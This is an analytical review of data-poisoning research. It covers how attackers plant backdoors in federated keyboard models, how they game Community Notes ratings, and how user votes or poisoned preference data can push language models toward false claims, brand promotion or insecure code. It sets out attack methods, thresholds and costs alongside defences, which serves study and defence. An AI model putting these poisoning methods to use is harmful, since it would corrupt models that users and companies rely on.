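Robust aggregation limits the influence of any minority, honest or hostile, so unlike a filter it doesn't have to tell poisoned data from honest data. Much of the research on it concerns federated learning, which lets phone keyboards learn from private typing without collecting the text.

### How a keyboard learns from typing

Google's keyboard app, Gboard, had over a billion installs in 2018, according to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018). Suppose it suggests "office" after "see you at the", but the user types "station". "Station" then serves as the correct answer in training. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), Google's description of its system, notes that training labels typically come from what users do anyway, such as clicking or typing.

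One round of training has four steps:

1. The server picks a small random set of phones and sends them the current model.
2. Each phone trains its copy on what its owner has typed.
3. Each phone sends back an update, which is the difference between its new weights and the ones it received.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

In symbols, this is

w_new = w + (1/m) · Σ (w_i − w)

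where w stands for the shared weights, w_i for phone *i*'s weights after training, and m for the number of phones in the round.

A keyboard user supplies both the text and the correct answer, so an attacker can control whole training examples just by typing. Model poisoning, which requires breaking into the phone's software, lets the attacker send back any numbers they choose.

### Five phones and one weight

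In a simple example, five phones each propose a change to a single weight. Four honest phones propose 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker's phone proposes *x*. The mean is (3.8 + *x*) / 5, so the attacker can set it to any value, for instance to 100 by proposing 496.2. The median is 1.0 if *x* is very large and 0.9 if *x* is very negative, so the attacker can only move it between those two honest values.

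*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that this weakness of the mean extends to whole updates. If the server adds up the updates using any fixed, non-zero weights, one participant who knows the other updates can make the sum equal anything they choose. Researchers call a participant who may send anything "Byzantine".

The median can move a weight in the wrong direction even when attackers are in the minority. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest participants propose changing a weight by −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, while two attackers propose −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which came from an honest participant but has the opposite sign from the honest average.

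### Median, trimmed mean, Krum and norm clipping

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two rules that treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the *m* proposed values for weight *k*:

g_k = median(x_1k, …, x_mk)

The trimmed mean removes the largest and smallest fraction β of the values and averages the rest:

g_k = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β)m)

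With five phones and β = 0.2, the server drops the lowest and highest values. In the example where the attacker proposes 496.2, the server averages the remaining values, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, to get 1.0.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. The server assumes that at most *f* of the *n* participants are hostile and gives each update V_i a score:

s(i) = Σ ‖V_i − V_j‖²

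The sum covers only the n − f − 2 updates closest to V_i, and the server adopts the update with the lowest score. If the sum covered every update, some attackers could send extreme values to pull the centre away from the honest updates, and another attacker could then get the lowest score by submitting that centre. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead of adopting one.

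Norm clipping keeps every update but shortens long ones. An update's norm, ‖V‖, is its overall length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. For a limit τ, the server replaces V with

V · min(1, τ/‖V‖)

and then averages as usual. If a tenth of the updates in a round are hostile, they can push the average by at most τ/10.

| Rule | What the server uses | Share of attackers it tolerates in theory |
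|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle value for each weight | Less than half |
| Trimmed mean | The average after cutting both ends | Up to β, which must be below half |
| Krum | One update with close neighbours | f < (n − 2)/2, or just under half |
| Norm clipping | Every update, shortened if necessary | No fixed limit; influence grows with the attackers' share |

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts Multi-Krum to tolerate any share below half, which is the best possible.

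These rules work well against crude attacks. Yin and colleagues trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits on 40 simulated machines, 5% of which relabelled every 0 as 9, every 1 as 8, and so on. With plain averaging, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

Yin and colleagues also proved that no rule can remove the attackers' influence entirely. Some error proportional to α/√n is unavoidable, where α is the attackers' share and *n* is now the number of examples on each machine. A phone holds few examples, so this error may be larger for a keyboard than for a data centre. The proofs behind the median, the trimmed mean and Krum also assume that all honest participants have similar data, but keyboard users write about different things in different ways.

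### A backdoor in a word predictor

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) simulated a keyboard with 83,293 participants, all Reddit users, who averaged 247 posts each. In each round, the server picked 100 of them at random. One backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", and the same method could insert a brand name.

The attacker trained a copy of the model that contained the backdoor, then multiplied its difference from the shared model by 100 to offset the averaging. Late in training, updates from honest users largely cancel one another, so the new shared model was close to the attacker's copy. A single attacker in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing the model's ordinary accuracy. Backdoors inserted in the first rounds soon faded, but those inserted late in training lasted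 a long time. This matters for a keyboard that keeps learning after release, because its model is always late in training.

An attacker who controlled 8 of 80,000 participants averaged a 50% success rate over 100 rounds. Attackers who could change only their training data needed many more participants. The paper gives the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5%, or about 2,000, in another.

Norm clipping undoes the multiplication by 100. In tests with 1,000 participants per round, the attack still worked against clipping and a little added noise if the attacker controlled at least 50 of the participants. Stricter clipping and heavier noise stopped it, but also made the model much worse at predicting words.

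The other rules did no better. Using the median lowered the model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack. Krum made the attack easier. Honest updates were widely scattered, so an attacker could have the closest neighbours by submitting several copies of a backdoored model close to the current one. Krum then selected the attacker's model, with no honest updates to dilute it.

### Small shifts by many workers

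Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that attackers can defeat these rules without sending any extreme values. They simulated 51 machines, each training on a random part of the same dataset, so the honest machines differed only by chance.

The attack exploits that ordinary variation. Suppose 24 of 50 machines are hostile. They need two more for a majority, so they choose a value just close enough to the mean that two honest machines will probably lie further out. By the paper's calculation, they can all report

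v = μ + 1.75σ

where μ is the honest mean for that weight and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the honest values usually vary. The median then falls on the false value. The attackers can estimate μ and σ from their own machines' data, without seeing anyone else's.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, on which the model was 59.6% accurate without an attack. The Bulyan rule combines Krum with a trimmed mean. In the attack on overall accuracy, 20% of the machines were hostile and shifted every weight by one standard deviation. In the backdoor attack, 24% were hostile and the trigger was a bright square in the corner of the picture.

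| Rule | Share of accuracy lost | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

Every robust rule did worse than plain averaging, because averaging diluted the small shifts with values from all the honest machines. Plain averaging is still unsafe, since one enormous update can ruin the average. With stronger settings on handwritten digits, the backdoor also worked every time under plain averaging.

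### Rare aeroplanes and rare names

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, chose backdoors that almost no honest user would contradict. They trained an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, a tweet classifier to label praise for the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative, and a word predictor to complete sentences about Athens with unpleasant words. The original training data contained none of these examples. The attacks worked when between 0.5% and 1% of participants were hostile.

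In the aeroplane and tweet tasks, they tested norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum and a median of whole updates. The attacker took part in one round in ten. Attackers who controlled their updates and kept them within the permitted length got past every rule. Attackers who could only change their training data got past clipping and the median, but Krum stopped them in both tasks and Multi-Krum did so only in the aeroplane task.

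Krum also rejected updates from honest participants. When Wang and colleagues gave ten honest participants Southwest pictures with the correct label, Krum never selected their updates, and Multi-Krum selected them only occasionally, when several were in the same round. In another test, Krum rejected an honest participant who had 588 correctly labelled pictures of a different airline's planes, and the model remained poor at recognising those planes. Anomaly filters also reject updates from honest participants.

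The attack weakened when honest participants also had the rare examples with correct labels, though it was still fairly strong when honest participants held half of those examples. As on the empty road in Texas, an attacker does best where few honest people contribute.

### Honest variety as cover

All three attacks exploit differences between honest users. A robust rule has to accept the range of updates that honest users' phones send, so a coordinated group can place its own updates at the edge of that range. Random differences between machines with similar data were enough for the attack by Baruch and colleagues to work. Updates from phones differ much more, because one owner may write about football in Spanish and another about tax law in English.

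Rare words make the problem worse. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' model, 94% of the weights represented individual words, and a phone changed only the weights for words its owner had used. Suppose three phones out of 100 have recently typed "Astoria". The other 97 send no change to the weights for that word, so the median change is zero. Using the median would block three attackers, but it would also stop three honest people from teaching the keyboard the name of their neighbourhood. Averaging with norm clipping would let changes from either group through.

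A company also cannot set the clipping limit low enough to exclude all backdoors. Small changes to the input can fool most neural networks, and Wang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a limited change to the weights can give such a network a backdoor. The smaller the input change that fools the network, the tighter the limit on the weight change.

### How many phones an attacker can get

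*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors included two Google employees, makes the strongest case for simple defences. It points out that earlier studies of attacks on overall accuracy typically had 50 to 100 participants, used all of them in every round and made 20% to 50% of them hostile. On an app with a billion installs, 25% would be 250 million hostile phones.

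They argue that an attacker could realistically poison the data on at most 0.1% of phones, or take over the software on at most 0.01%. To take over the software, the attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, rent a network of hacked phones, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would also have to evade security scans and keep up with Google's changes to its training code. An attacker who could do all this could make more money from bank fraud than from making a keyboard's suggestions worse.

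Shejwalkar and colleagues then designed attacks stronger than existing ones and tested them on three datasets, with 1,000 to 34,000 participants. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, the realistic attacks reduced the model's accuracy by at most about one percentage point. In most tests, this held even when 1% of participants were hostile. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% hostile, models using Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and those using norm clipping lost less than 5%. Norm clipping takes far less computation than Krum, which compares every pair of updates. Against attackers who could only poison data, limiting how much data each phone contributes was highly effective.

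Even plain averaging held up fairly well, although the paper is inconsistent about how well. For handwritten characters, its introduction reports losses of 2 points from poisoned data and 10 from poisoned updates, while its results section puts them at about 5 and 2. Plain averaging held up mainly because the server picks phones at random. If 0.01% of phones are hostile and the server picks 50, only about one round in 200 includes a hostile phone. But the paper notes that real systems may pick up to 5,000. At that size, about two rounds in five would include a hostile phone, and a single unclipped update can wreck the model. The experiments scored each run by its best accuracy in any round, so a model that collapsed later could still score well. That is a fair measure for a company that keeps old checkpoints and notices the collapse, but it makes plain averaging look safer than it is.

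The two sides mostly tested different things:

| Study | Aim of the attack | Hostile participants |
|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Backdoor | 0.01% without clipping; 5% of a round with it |
| Baruch and colleagues | Lower accuracy, or a backdoor | 20–24% |
| Wang and colleagues | Backdoor on rare inputs | 0.5–1% |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Lower accuracy | Up to 0.1% with poisoned data, or 0.01% with poisoned updates, as the realistic range |

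Shejwalkar and colleagues have the better argument about attacks on overall accuracy. Nobody is likely to control a fifth of Gboard's phones, so Baruch and colleagues' results have little bearing on a keyboard. They are more relevant when there are few participants, as in a group of hospitals, although Shejwalkar and colleagues think contracts and professional security make such attacks unlikely there too.

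The argument also applies to some backdoors. If 0.01% of phones are hostile, a round of 1,000 will almost never include the 50 hostile phones that Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed once clipping was on. According to Wang and colleagues, Sun and co-authors found that clipping and a little noise largely stopped attacks that try to replace the whole model at once. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also describes such attacks as less realistic in practice, and notes that later training may erase a lone attacker's backdoor.

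The remaining danger is a slow backdoor on a rare phrase. It can leave overall accuracy unchanged, and repeated small changes can add up when few honest users' updates counteract them. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker who took part only rarely could still insert such a backdoor if training went on long enough. But the lowest share of hostile participants they tested was 50 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for poisoned updates, and 5 times what they consider realistic for poisoned data. None of these studies tested a rare-phrase backdoor with clipping at the realistic shares, so the dispute remains open for the attack that matters most to a seller who wants one brand name suggested.

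Gboard probably already clips updates to protect privacy. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes its use of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the model. The usual method clips each phone's update and adds noise to the average. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a newer Gboard system that trained an English model in three weeks instead of two months. Its privacy calculation depends on how many training rounds a phone joins and the gap between those rounds, so limiting how many or how often would also slow a lone attacker. Krum and the median would be harder to add because they need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server.

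### When one person owns many phones

Under all these rules, a person who controls many phones counts as many participants. A person with more than half the phones in a round controls the median, just as a majority of fake cars controlled the speed that Waze displayed. With clipping, 100 phones have 100 times the influence of one. A share of 0.01% is therefore realistic only if fake phones are expensive. Shejwalkar and colleagues explicitly assume that the company has already dealt with Sybil attacks, and argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should improve its device checks before it uses federated learning.

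At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, not counting the work of breaking into them. That is too much for most sellers but not for a government. If programs could pass as phones, as they did on Waze, the cost would almost disappear.

FoolsGold, a defence that Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, tries to recognise fake phones by the similarity of their updates. Phones that share an owner and a goal tend to push the model in the same direction round after round, while honest phones push in many directions. FoolsGold therefore compares the directions of participants' past updates and gives less weight to those that are unusually alike. This is nearly the opposite of Krum, which favours updates with close neighbours. FoolsGold benefits from the variety among honest users and does not require the attackers to be in the minority.

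That advantage depends on honest users differing from one another. Baruch and colleagues note that FoolsGold relies heavily on this difference and would not suit machines with similar data. Keyboard users who all type the name of the same new film might look like one attacker. A single hostile phone has no other hostile phone to resemble, and an attacker with many phones can give them different tasks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues have already split a backdoor into several updates that add up to the whole, and those updates need not look alike.

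### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, uses differences between users in another way. Users write short notes to add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. A note becomes public only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, so many ratings from one side are not enough.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the calculation. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful, and the system predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

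μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously the user tends to rate, f_u is the user's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant. X represents viewpoint as a single number, which usually corresponds to political orientation. The remaining term, i_n, is the helpfulness that slant cannot explain, and X normally requires it to exceed 0.40. If a thousand people on one side praise a note, the system attributes most of the praise to f_u · f_n, and i_n stays low.

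The system is vulnerable because it infers each user's viewpoint from past ratings, and attackers can choose the ratings their own accounts give. Selvam and colleagues used X's published data to simulate 100 fake accounts. Each account rated 100 existing notes to appear to hold a particular viewpoint, and together the accounts covered most of the range of viewpoints. They could then all support the same note and look like opponents who agreed.

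The researchers next calculated how many added ratings it would take to publish notes less than two weeks old. Fewer than ten were enough for 7.0% of notes with below-median scores if the ratings spanned the range of viewpoints that the fake accounts had reached, and for 10.7% if they spanned the full range found among real users. Fewer than ten were enough for 27% to 32% of all notes below the publication threshold, but none of the worst notes could be published with so few. Because X requires a verified phone number, the researchers estimated that each account would cost $3 a month and an attack about $30 per note.

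A "not helpful" rating can even raise a note's score under the formula. If the note's supporters are all moderately on one side, a rejection from someone more extreme on that side makes the note look less partisan.

Attackers can also hide helpful notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated raters whose behaviour matched the system's assumptions. Hostile raters could suppress helpful notes with a particular slant, and leave other notes largely unaffected, when they made up between 5% and 20% of all raters, depending on how polarised the others were. This is equivalent to targeted poisoning, although that share would be hard to reach across the whole of X.

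Both studies simulate the core formula, but X has further safeguards. It looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, much as FoolsGold looks for similar updates, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A badly rated note that becomes public also attracts new ratings, which may lead to its removal. However, *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that since late 2025 X has also used a second model to publish notes with fewer ratings. This gets corrections out sooner but probably leaves an attacker with fewer honest ratings to outweigh.

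Selvam and colleagues, most of whom work on Community Notes at X, also added a safeguard that stops attackers from choosing their target. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, calculates a second score from those ratings alone, and withholds a note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost from $30 to roughly $3,000. That estimate comes from the researchers' cost model, not from a test against real attackers. Random selection helps only while fake accounts are a small share of the total. If 10% of all raters were hostile, about 10% of the sample would be too, and that share is within the range that suppressed helpful notes in the 2025 simulation.

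## How one user's votes can change a language model

When a company trains a chatbot on users' votes, the training method combines them, usually without taking the median or trimming the extremes. One person's influence therefore depends largely on the formula that turns approval into changes to the weights.

### Training on pairs and on single votes

The older form of preference tuning has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method, DPO, that skips the reward model and learns straight from comparisons. For each comparison, training tries to reduce the loss

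L = −log σ(β·r(x, y_w) − β·r(x, y_l))

where r(x, y) = log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

*x* is the prompt, y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l is the one they rejected. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the current model, with weights θ, gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under a copy of the model frozen before training. The log-ratio *r* is therefore zero for every answer at the start, and becomes positive for answers that training has made more likely. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number that controls how far the model drifts from the frozen copy.

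Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The two values of *r* are then 0.69 and −0.69, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. Each comparison pushes the probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, with a strength proportional to σ(β·r(x, y_l) − β·r(x, y_w)). The σ term is 0.5 at the start, falls towards 0 as the model shifts towards the answer the voter preferred, and rises towards 1 if the model shifts towards the rejected one.

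DPO needs pairs, but a thumbs-up button yields a verdict on a single answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such verdicts, based on Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people value gains and losses. For one vote it is

L = λ − λ·σ(f·β·(r(x, y) − z_0))

where *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The symbols *x*, *y*, *r* and σ mean the same as in DPO, and β again affects drift, by setting how quickly the loss levels off. The reference point z_0 is the average of *r* over the answers the current model would give, which measures how far it has moved from the frozen copy overall. Approval therefore reduces the loss only if it raises an answer's probability by more than the general drift. Computing z_0 exactly would be slow, so training estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts.

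The last symbol, λ, is the weight of a vote, and it can differ between approvals and rejections. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that the approvals' total is between 1 and 1.5 times the rejections' total. If users press thumbs-down ten times as often as thumbs-up, each thumbs-up then counts 10 to 15 times as much as a thumbs-down. That makes sense for honest data, but an attacker's approvals would get the same extra weight.

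In tests on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. Single votes are also cheaper to collect and more plentiful than comparisons, so a company with a thumbs-up button has good reason to use a method like KTO.

### Rewarding an answer that appears half the time

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker who writes prompts and votes on the model's answers but cannot write those answers. If the attacker asks a plain question about an animal that does not exist, the model will rarely produce the particular falsehood the attacker wants, so the attacker usually has nothing to vote up. A prompt that makes the model state the falsehood every time does not help either, because approval cannot raise the probability of an answer the model already always gives.

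An attacker's votes have the most effect when the model already gives the false reply about half the time. Suppose the model has two possible replies to a prompt and gives the false one with probability *p*. A thumbs-up on the false reply shifts the model's log-odds by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. The attacker can cast that vote only when the false reply appears, so the expected shift per prompt is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%.

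Hillel and colleagues therefore used prompts that put the model close to an even choice. The uncertainty about which reply will appear better explains what sets these prompts apart than *r* being near zero, which is part of their explanation. *r* can't distinguish these prompts because it is zero for every answer when training begins.

The votes also have to change the model's answers to ordinary questions, which look nothing like the attacker's prompts. Neither loss guarantees this, but it can happen because the same weights produce the answers to both, so a change that favours a claim in one context may favour it in others.

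When prompted to give the attacker's reply, GPT-5 did so 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B 47%. Zephyr-7B-beta, an older open model, included the reply in 68% of its responses, sometimes with extra text around it. A voter could therefore collect plenty of false answers to reward.

### Two hundred poisoned examples

In most of the experiments, Hillel and colleagues used KTO to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, and represented honest users' votes. The researchers also checked their results on the Qwen model. They assembled the poisoned examples with scripts instead of voting on a live system, but kept to a format that a user could produce.

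The targets were invented animals, false financial news such as a 9% one-day fall in US shares, and code that contacts a financial website without checking the server's identity. Some tests asked the model to choose between an unpoisoned answer and a poisoned one. Others asked an open question, and GPT-4o judged whether the reply was poisoned.

| Target | Test | Poisoned examples | Before | After |
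|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Two options | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animals, with the target question added to the prompts | Two options | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 65% |
| Financial news | Two options | 200 of 2,000 | 34% | 81% |
| Financial news | Two options | 100 of 10,100 | 34% | 73% |
| Insecure code | Two options | 200 of 2,000 | Not stated | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open answer | 200 of 2,000 | Not stated | 60% |
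| Invented animals and news | Open answer | 100 to 2,000, in sets of 1,000 to 5,000 | Not stated | No clear change |
| Preliminary large run | Open answer | 5,000 of 10,000 | Not stated | 16% |

A score of 51% on two-option questions is about what guessing would give, so the votes had turned a model that nearly always rejected the false claim into one with no preference. At 65%, the model preferred the false claim, but not strongly.

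For comparison, the researchers trained a model on examples that paired the ordinary question with the false answer. Only an attacker with direct access to the data could write such examples. This model chose the falsehood 97% of the time and stated it in 93% of open answers. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model new false facts as well as a new tone. An attacker with only prompts and votes does worse because much of the effect does not carry over from the artificial prompts to the ordinary question.

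In the news test, the attack raised how often Zephyr chose the false headline from 34% to 81%. The increase was 47 points, so the 81% figure alone overstates the attack's effect. Hillel and colleagues argue that the high baseline makes their result conservative, since the attack had to overcome a noisy starting point. But the high baseline seems at least as likely to have helped the attack, because a model that already chooses the false headline a third of the time should be easier to shift than one that rarely chooses it.

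The insecure code is the most worrying result. After training on 200 examples, Zephyr included the flaw in 60% of open answers, although the paper's text does not give the rate before training. Zephyr could already write the request both ways, so the votes only had to make one more likely. Hillel and colleagues think this is why code was easier to poison than invented animals. A sealant maker's task is closer to the code test, since a chatbot that can already name several brands only has to be made more likely to name one of them.

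The poisoning hardly changed the model's general ability. In the experiment with invented animals, for example, scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed at around 60%, so a company that checked only overall quality would have released the poisoned model.

The effect was much weaker with DPO. On the same invented-animal data, the false claim appeared in 11% of two-option choices and 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which is hard to accept because KTO's rates were 51% and 65%. Their wording also leaves unclear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase. The result suggests that the choice of loss matters, but one weak effect under one set of training settings doesn't show that DPO is safe.

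None of the experiments attacked a commercial system. GPT-5 was used only to check that a strong model would follow the prompts. A commercial chatbot may be far larger, combine votes with other signals, and have safeguards that outsiders cannot see. But the voting would be easy. If half the attempts produce the false reply and each takes a minute, one person could cast 200 approvals in under seven hours. Some users already approve of harmful answers for their own reasons. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real chat in which someone praised replies that broke the model's safety rules.

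### Choosing a false answer and writing one

The model's open answers barely changed in the tests where its choices between two options changed a great deal. A false answer only has to become more likely than one alternative for the model to choose it from two options, but to appear in an open answer it has to be likely relative to everything else the model might write.

Suppose a model would write a particular false sentence once in a billion replies and a particular true one once in a million. If training makes the false sentence 10,000 times more likely, a direct comparison will now show it as more likely than the true one, but the model will still write it only once in 100,000 open-ended replies.

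*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap. Its DPO experiments poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to make models express a negative view of AI whenever a trigger appeared. The attack increased such answers, but the preference the models learned carried over only partly to what they wrote.

The two-option figures therefore overstate what most users would see. They are more relevant when someone asks a chatbot which of two sealants to buy, a common kind of question and the one a seller cares about most.

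### Whether honest votes dilute poisoned ones

In the news test, a few hundred poisoned votes still swayed the model when honest votes far outnumbered them. When the poisoned share fell from 10% to about 1% and the number of poisoned examples halved, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, down from 81%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. They suggest that poisoned examples all push the weights in the same direction, while honest votes on other subjects push in unrelated directions and so don't cancel them.

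The strongest evidence for this view comes from pretraining, a different kind of training in which a model learns from scratch on general text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of every size, making them write gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

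Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models on example conversations. In these tests the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean ones as when there were 1,000.

An attacker should find it harder to change a model with votes than to plant these backdoors. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attacker wrote the poisoned text, which averaged 1,680 tokens (word fragments) per document in pretraining, while a voter can only approve or disapprove of text the model wrote. The backdoors also used a trigger that clean data never contradicted, whereas a voter who wants to change the answer to an ordinary question may face honest users who vote on the same question. Souly and colleagues did not test preference tuning, so their figure of 250 documents does not directly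 show how many votes an attacker needs.

They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. If a model keeps learning from users, later rounds of training might therefore gradually remove the poison's effect, unless the attacker keeps voting.

Theory seems to point the other way. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a result by Nika and co-authors that an attacker who adds poisoned comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the dataset. Yang and colleagues themselves studied an attacker who flips the labels on existing comparisons. For a simplified model trained with DPO, they proved that reaching the attacker's goal exactly takes at least

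‖g‖ / (2β)

flips. Here *g* is the slope of the loss on the honest data at the weights the attacker wants, and ‖g‖ is its length. It measures how hard the honest data would pull the model away from those weights.

Dividing the honest votes by subject makes the two findings easier to reconcile. Honest comparisons about sealant make *g* longer, because they pull against a model that favours the wrong brand, while comparisons about wiring hardly affect its length. The attacker therefore needs about twice as many flips if the whole dataset doubles, sealant included, but few or no extra flips if it grows only through votes on other subjects. The 10,000 clean examples in the news experiment came from a general collection, so they mostly added votes on other subjects.

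Honest votes on the same subject can give more protection. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update favours the answer with more support when voters disagree about two answers and approvals and rejections have equal weight. A model trained with DPO can end up more likely to write the minority's answer if the frozen copy already strongly favoured it. Under KTO, an attacker would so need to outvote the honest users on that subject, much as fake cars had to outnumber real ones at a particular place on Waze. That may take few votes, because a chatbot with ten million votes may have only thirty on a minor brand of sealant.

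It is still unclear how far the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share of all votes at a commercial scale. One hundred poisoned votes among ten million would be a share a thousand times smaller than in the news test. Companies may also average thousands of examples into each weight update, compared with 33 in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, which could reduce the effect of each poisoned vote.

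### Attackers with other kinds of control

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models against an attacker who can rewrite whole training examples. In one attack, they poisoned 3% of the comparisons by adding a trigger to the prompts and editing the preferred answers to mention a company or political subject, then trained with DPO.

Averaged over four subjects, the trigger raised mentions by less than 1 percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models were not consistently safer. Changing only the trigger raised the success rate from 6% to 97% in one 8-billion-parameter model. A result for one model and one wording is therefore a poor guide to results for others, including the results in *LLM Hypnosis*.

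Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%. For mentions of Tesla by the same 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the formula

log f = 143.37·r − 7.41

where *f* is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla and *r* here is the poisoned fraction of the data. They take this as evidence that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The formula implies something less alarming. With no poison, *f* is about 0.06%. At a share of 0.01% it is still about 0.06%, at 1% it is 0.25%, and at 3% it is 4.5%. Small shares had very little effect in this test. It can't settle whether count or share matters, however, because the dataset stayed the same size, so both rose together.

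Training methods also differ in how vulnerable they are. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough for a backdoor under DPO, while attacks on PPO, a common method that uses a separate reward model, needed at least 4%. DPO was the less vulnerable method in *LLM Hypnosis*, but the attacker and the method compared with DPO were different.

An attacker may not need to vote at all. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied malicious users who supply only prompts, while the company's reward model scores the answers. Limits on voting would not stop these users. One of the methods studied looks for prompts that draw out toxic answers the reward model still scores highly. When these prompts made up 1% of the data, answers to prompts containing a chosen trigger word were up to twice as toxic.

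Paid raters control only the labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack in which a rater flips selected labels so that the model learns to write noticeably longer answers.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) asked how few labels such a rater needs to flip. In their basic setting, a reward model scores an answer by multiplying each of a fixed set of features by a learned weight and adding the results. If there are many more comparisons than features, different sets of flips can have the same effect on the weights, and the attacker can choose the smallest set. A reward model with more features leaves the attacker less choice, so the attack needs at least as many flips. The proofs assume that the attacker sees the whole labelled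 dataset, which an ordinary chatbot user does not.

### Defences tested on preference data

Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences. The published defence tests described below used attackers who flip labels or plant triggers, so none measures protection against someone who writes prompts and votes on the model's own replies.

| Defence | Attacker in the test |
|---|---|
| Conventional filters | Flips selected labels |
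| Alternative losses, including a noise-tolerant one | Swaps preferred and rejected answers and adds a trigger |
| Removing high-impact comparisons | Flips selected labels |

*SAFER* (2025) cites work in which flipping 0.3% of preference labels got past conventional defences. Kusaka and colleagues say earlier tests showed that existing defences give limited protection against flipped labels. Flipping a label leaves the text unchanged, so a filter that looks for strange writing won't detect it.

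The poison in *LLM Hypnosis* should be easier to spot, because the attacker's prompts contain the false text that the model then repeats. Ordinary users seldom dictate an answer and then upvote it. A company could discard votes on replies that mostly copy the prompt. This would take little work and would probably stop the published version of the attack, but an adaptive attacker would look for less obvious ways to get the same reply. Outlier filters are also weak against attackers who know how they work.

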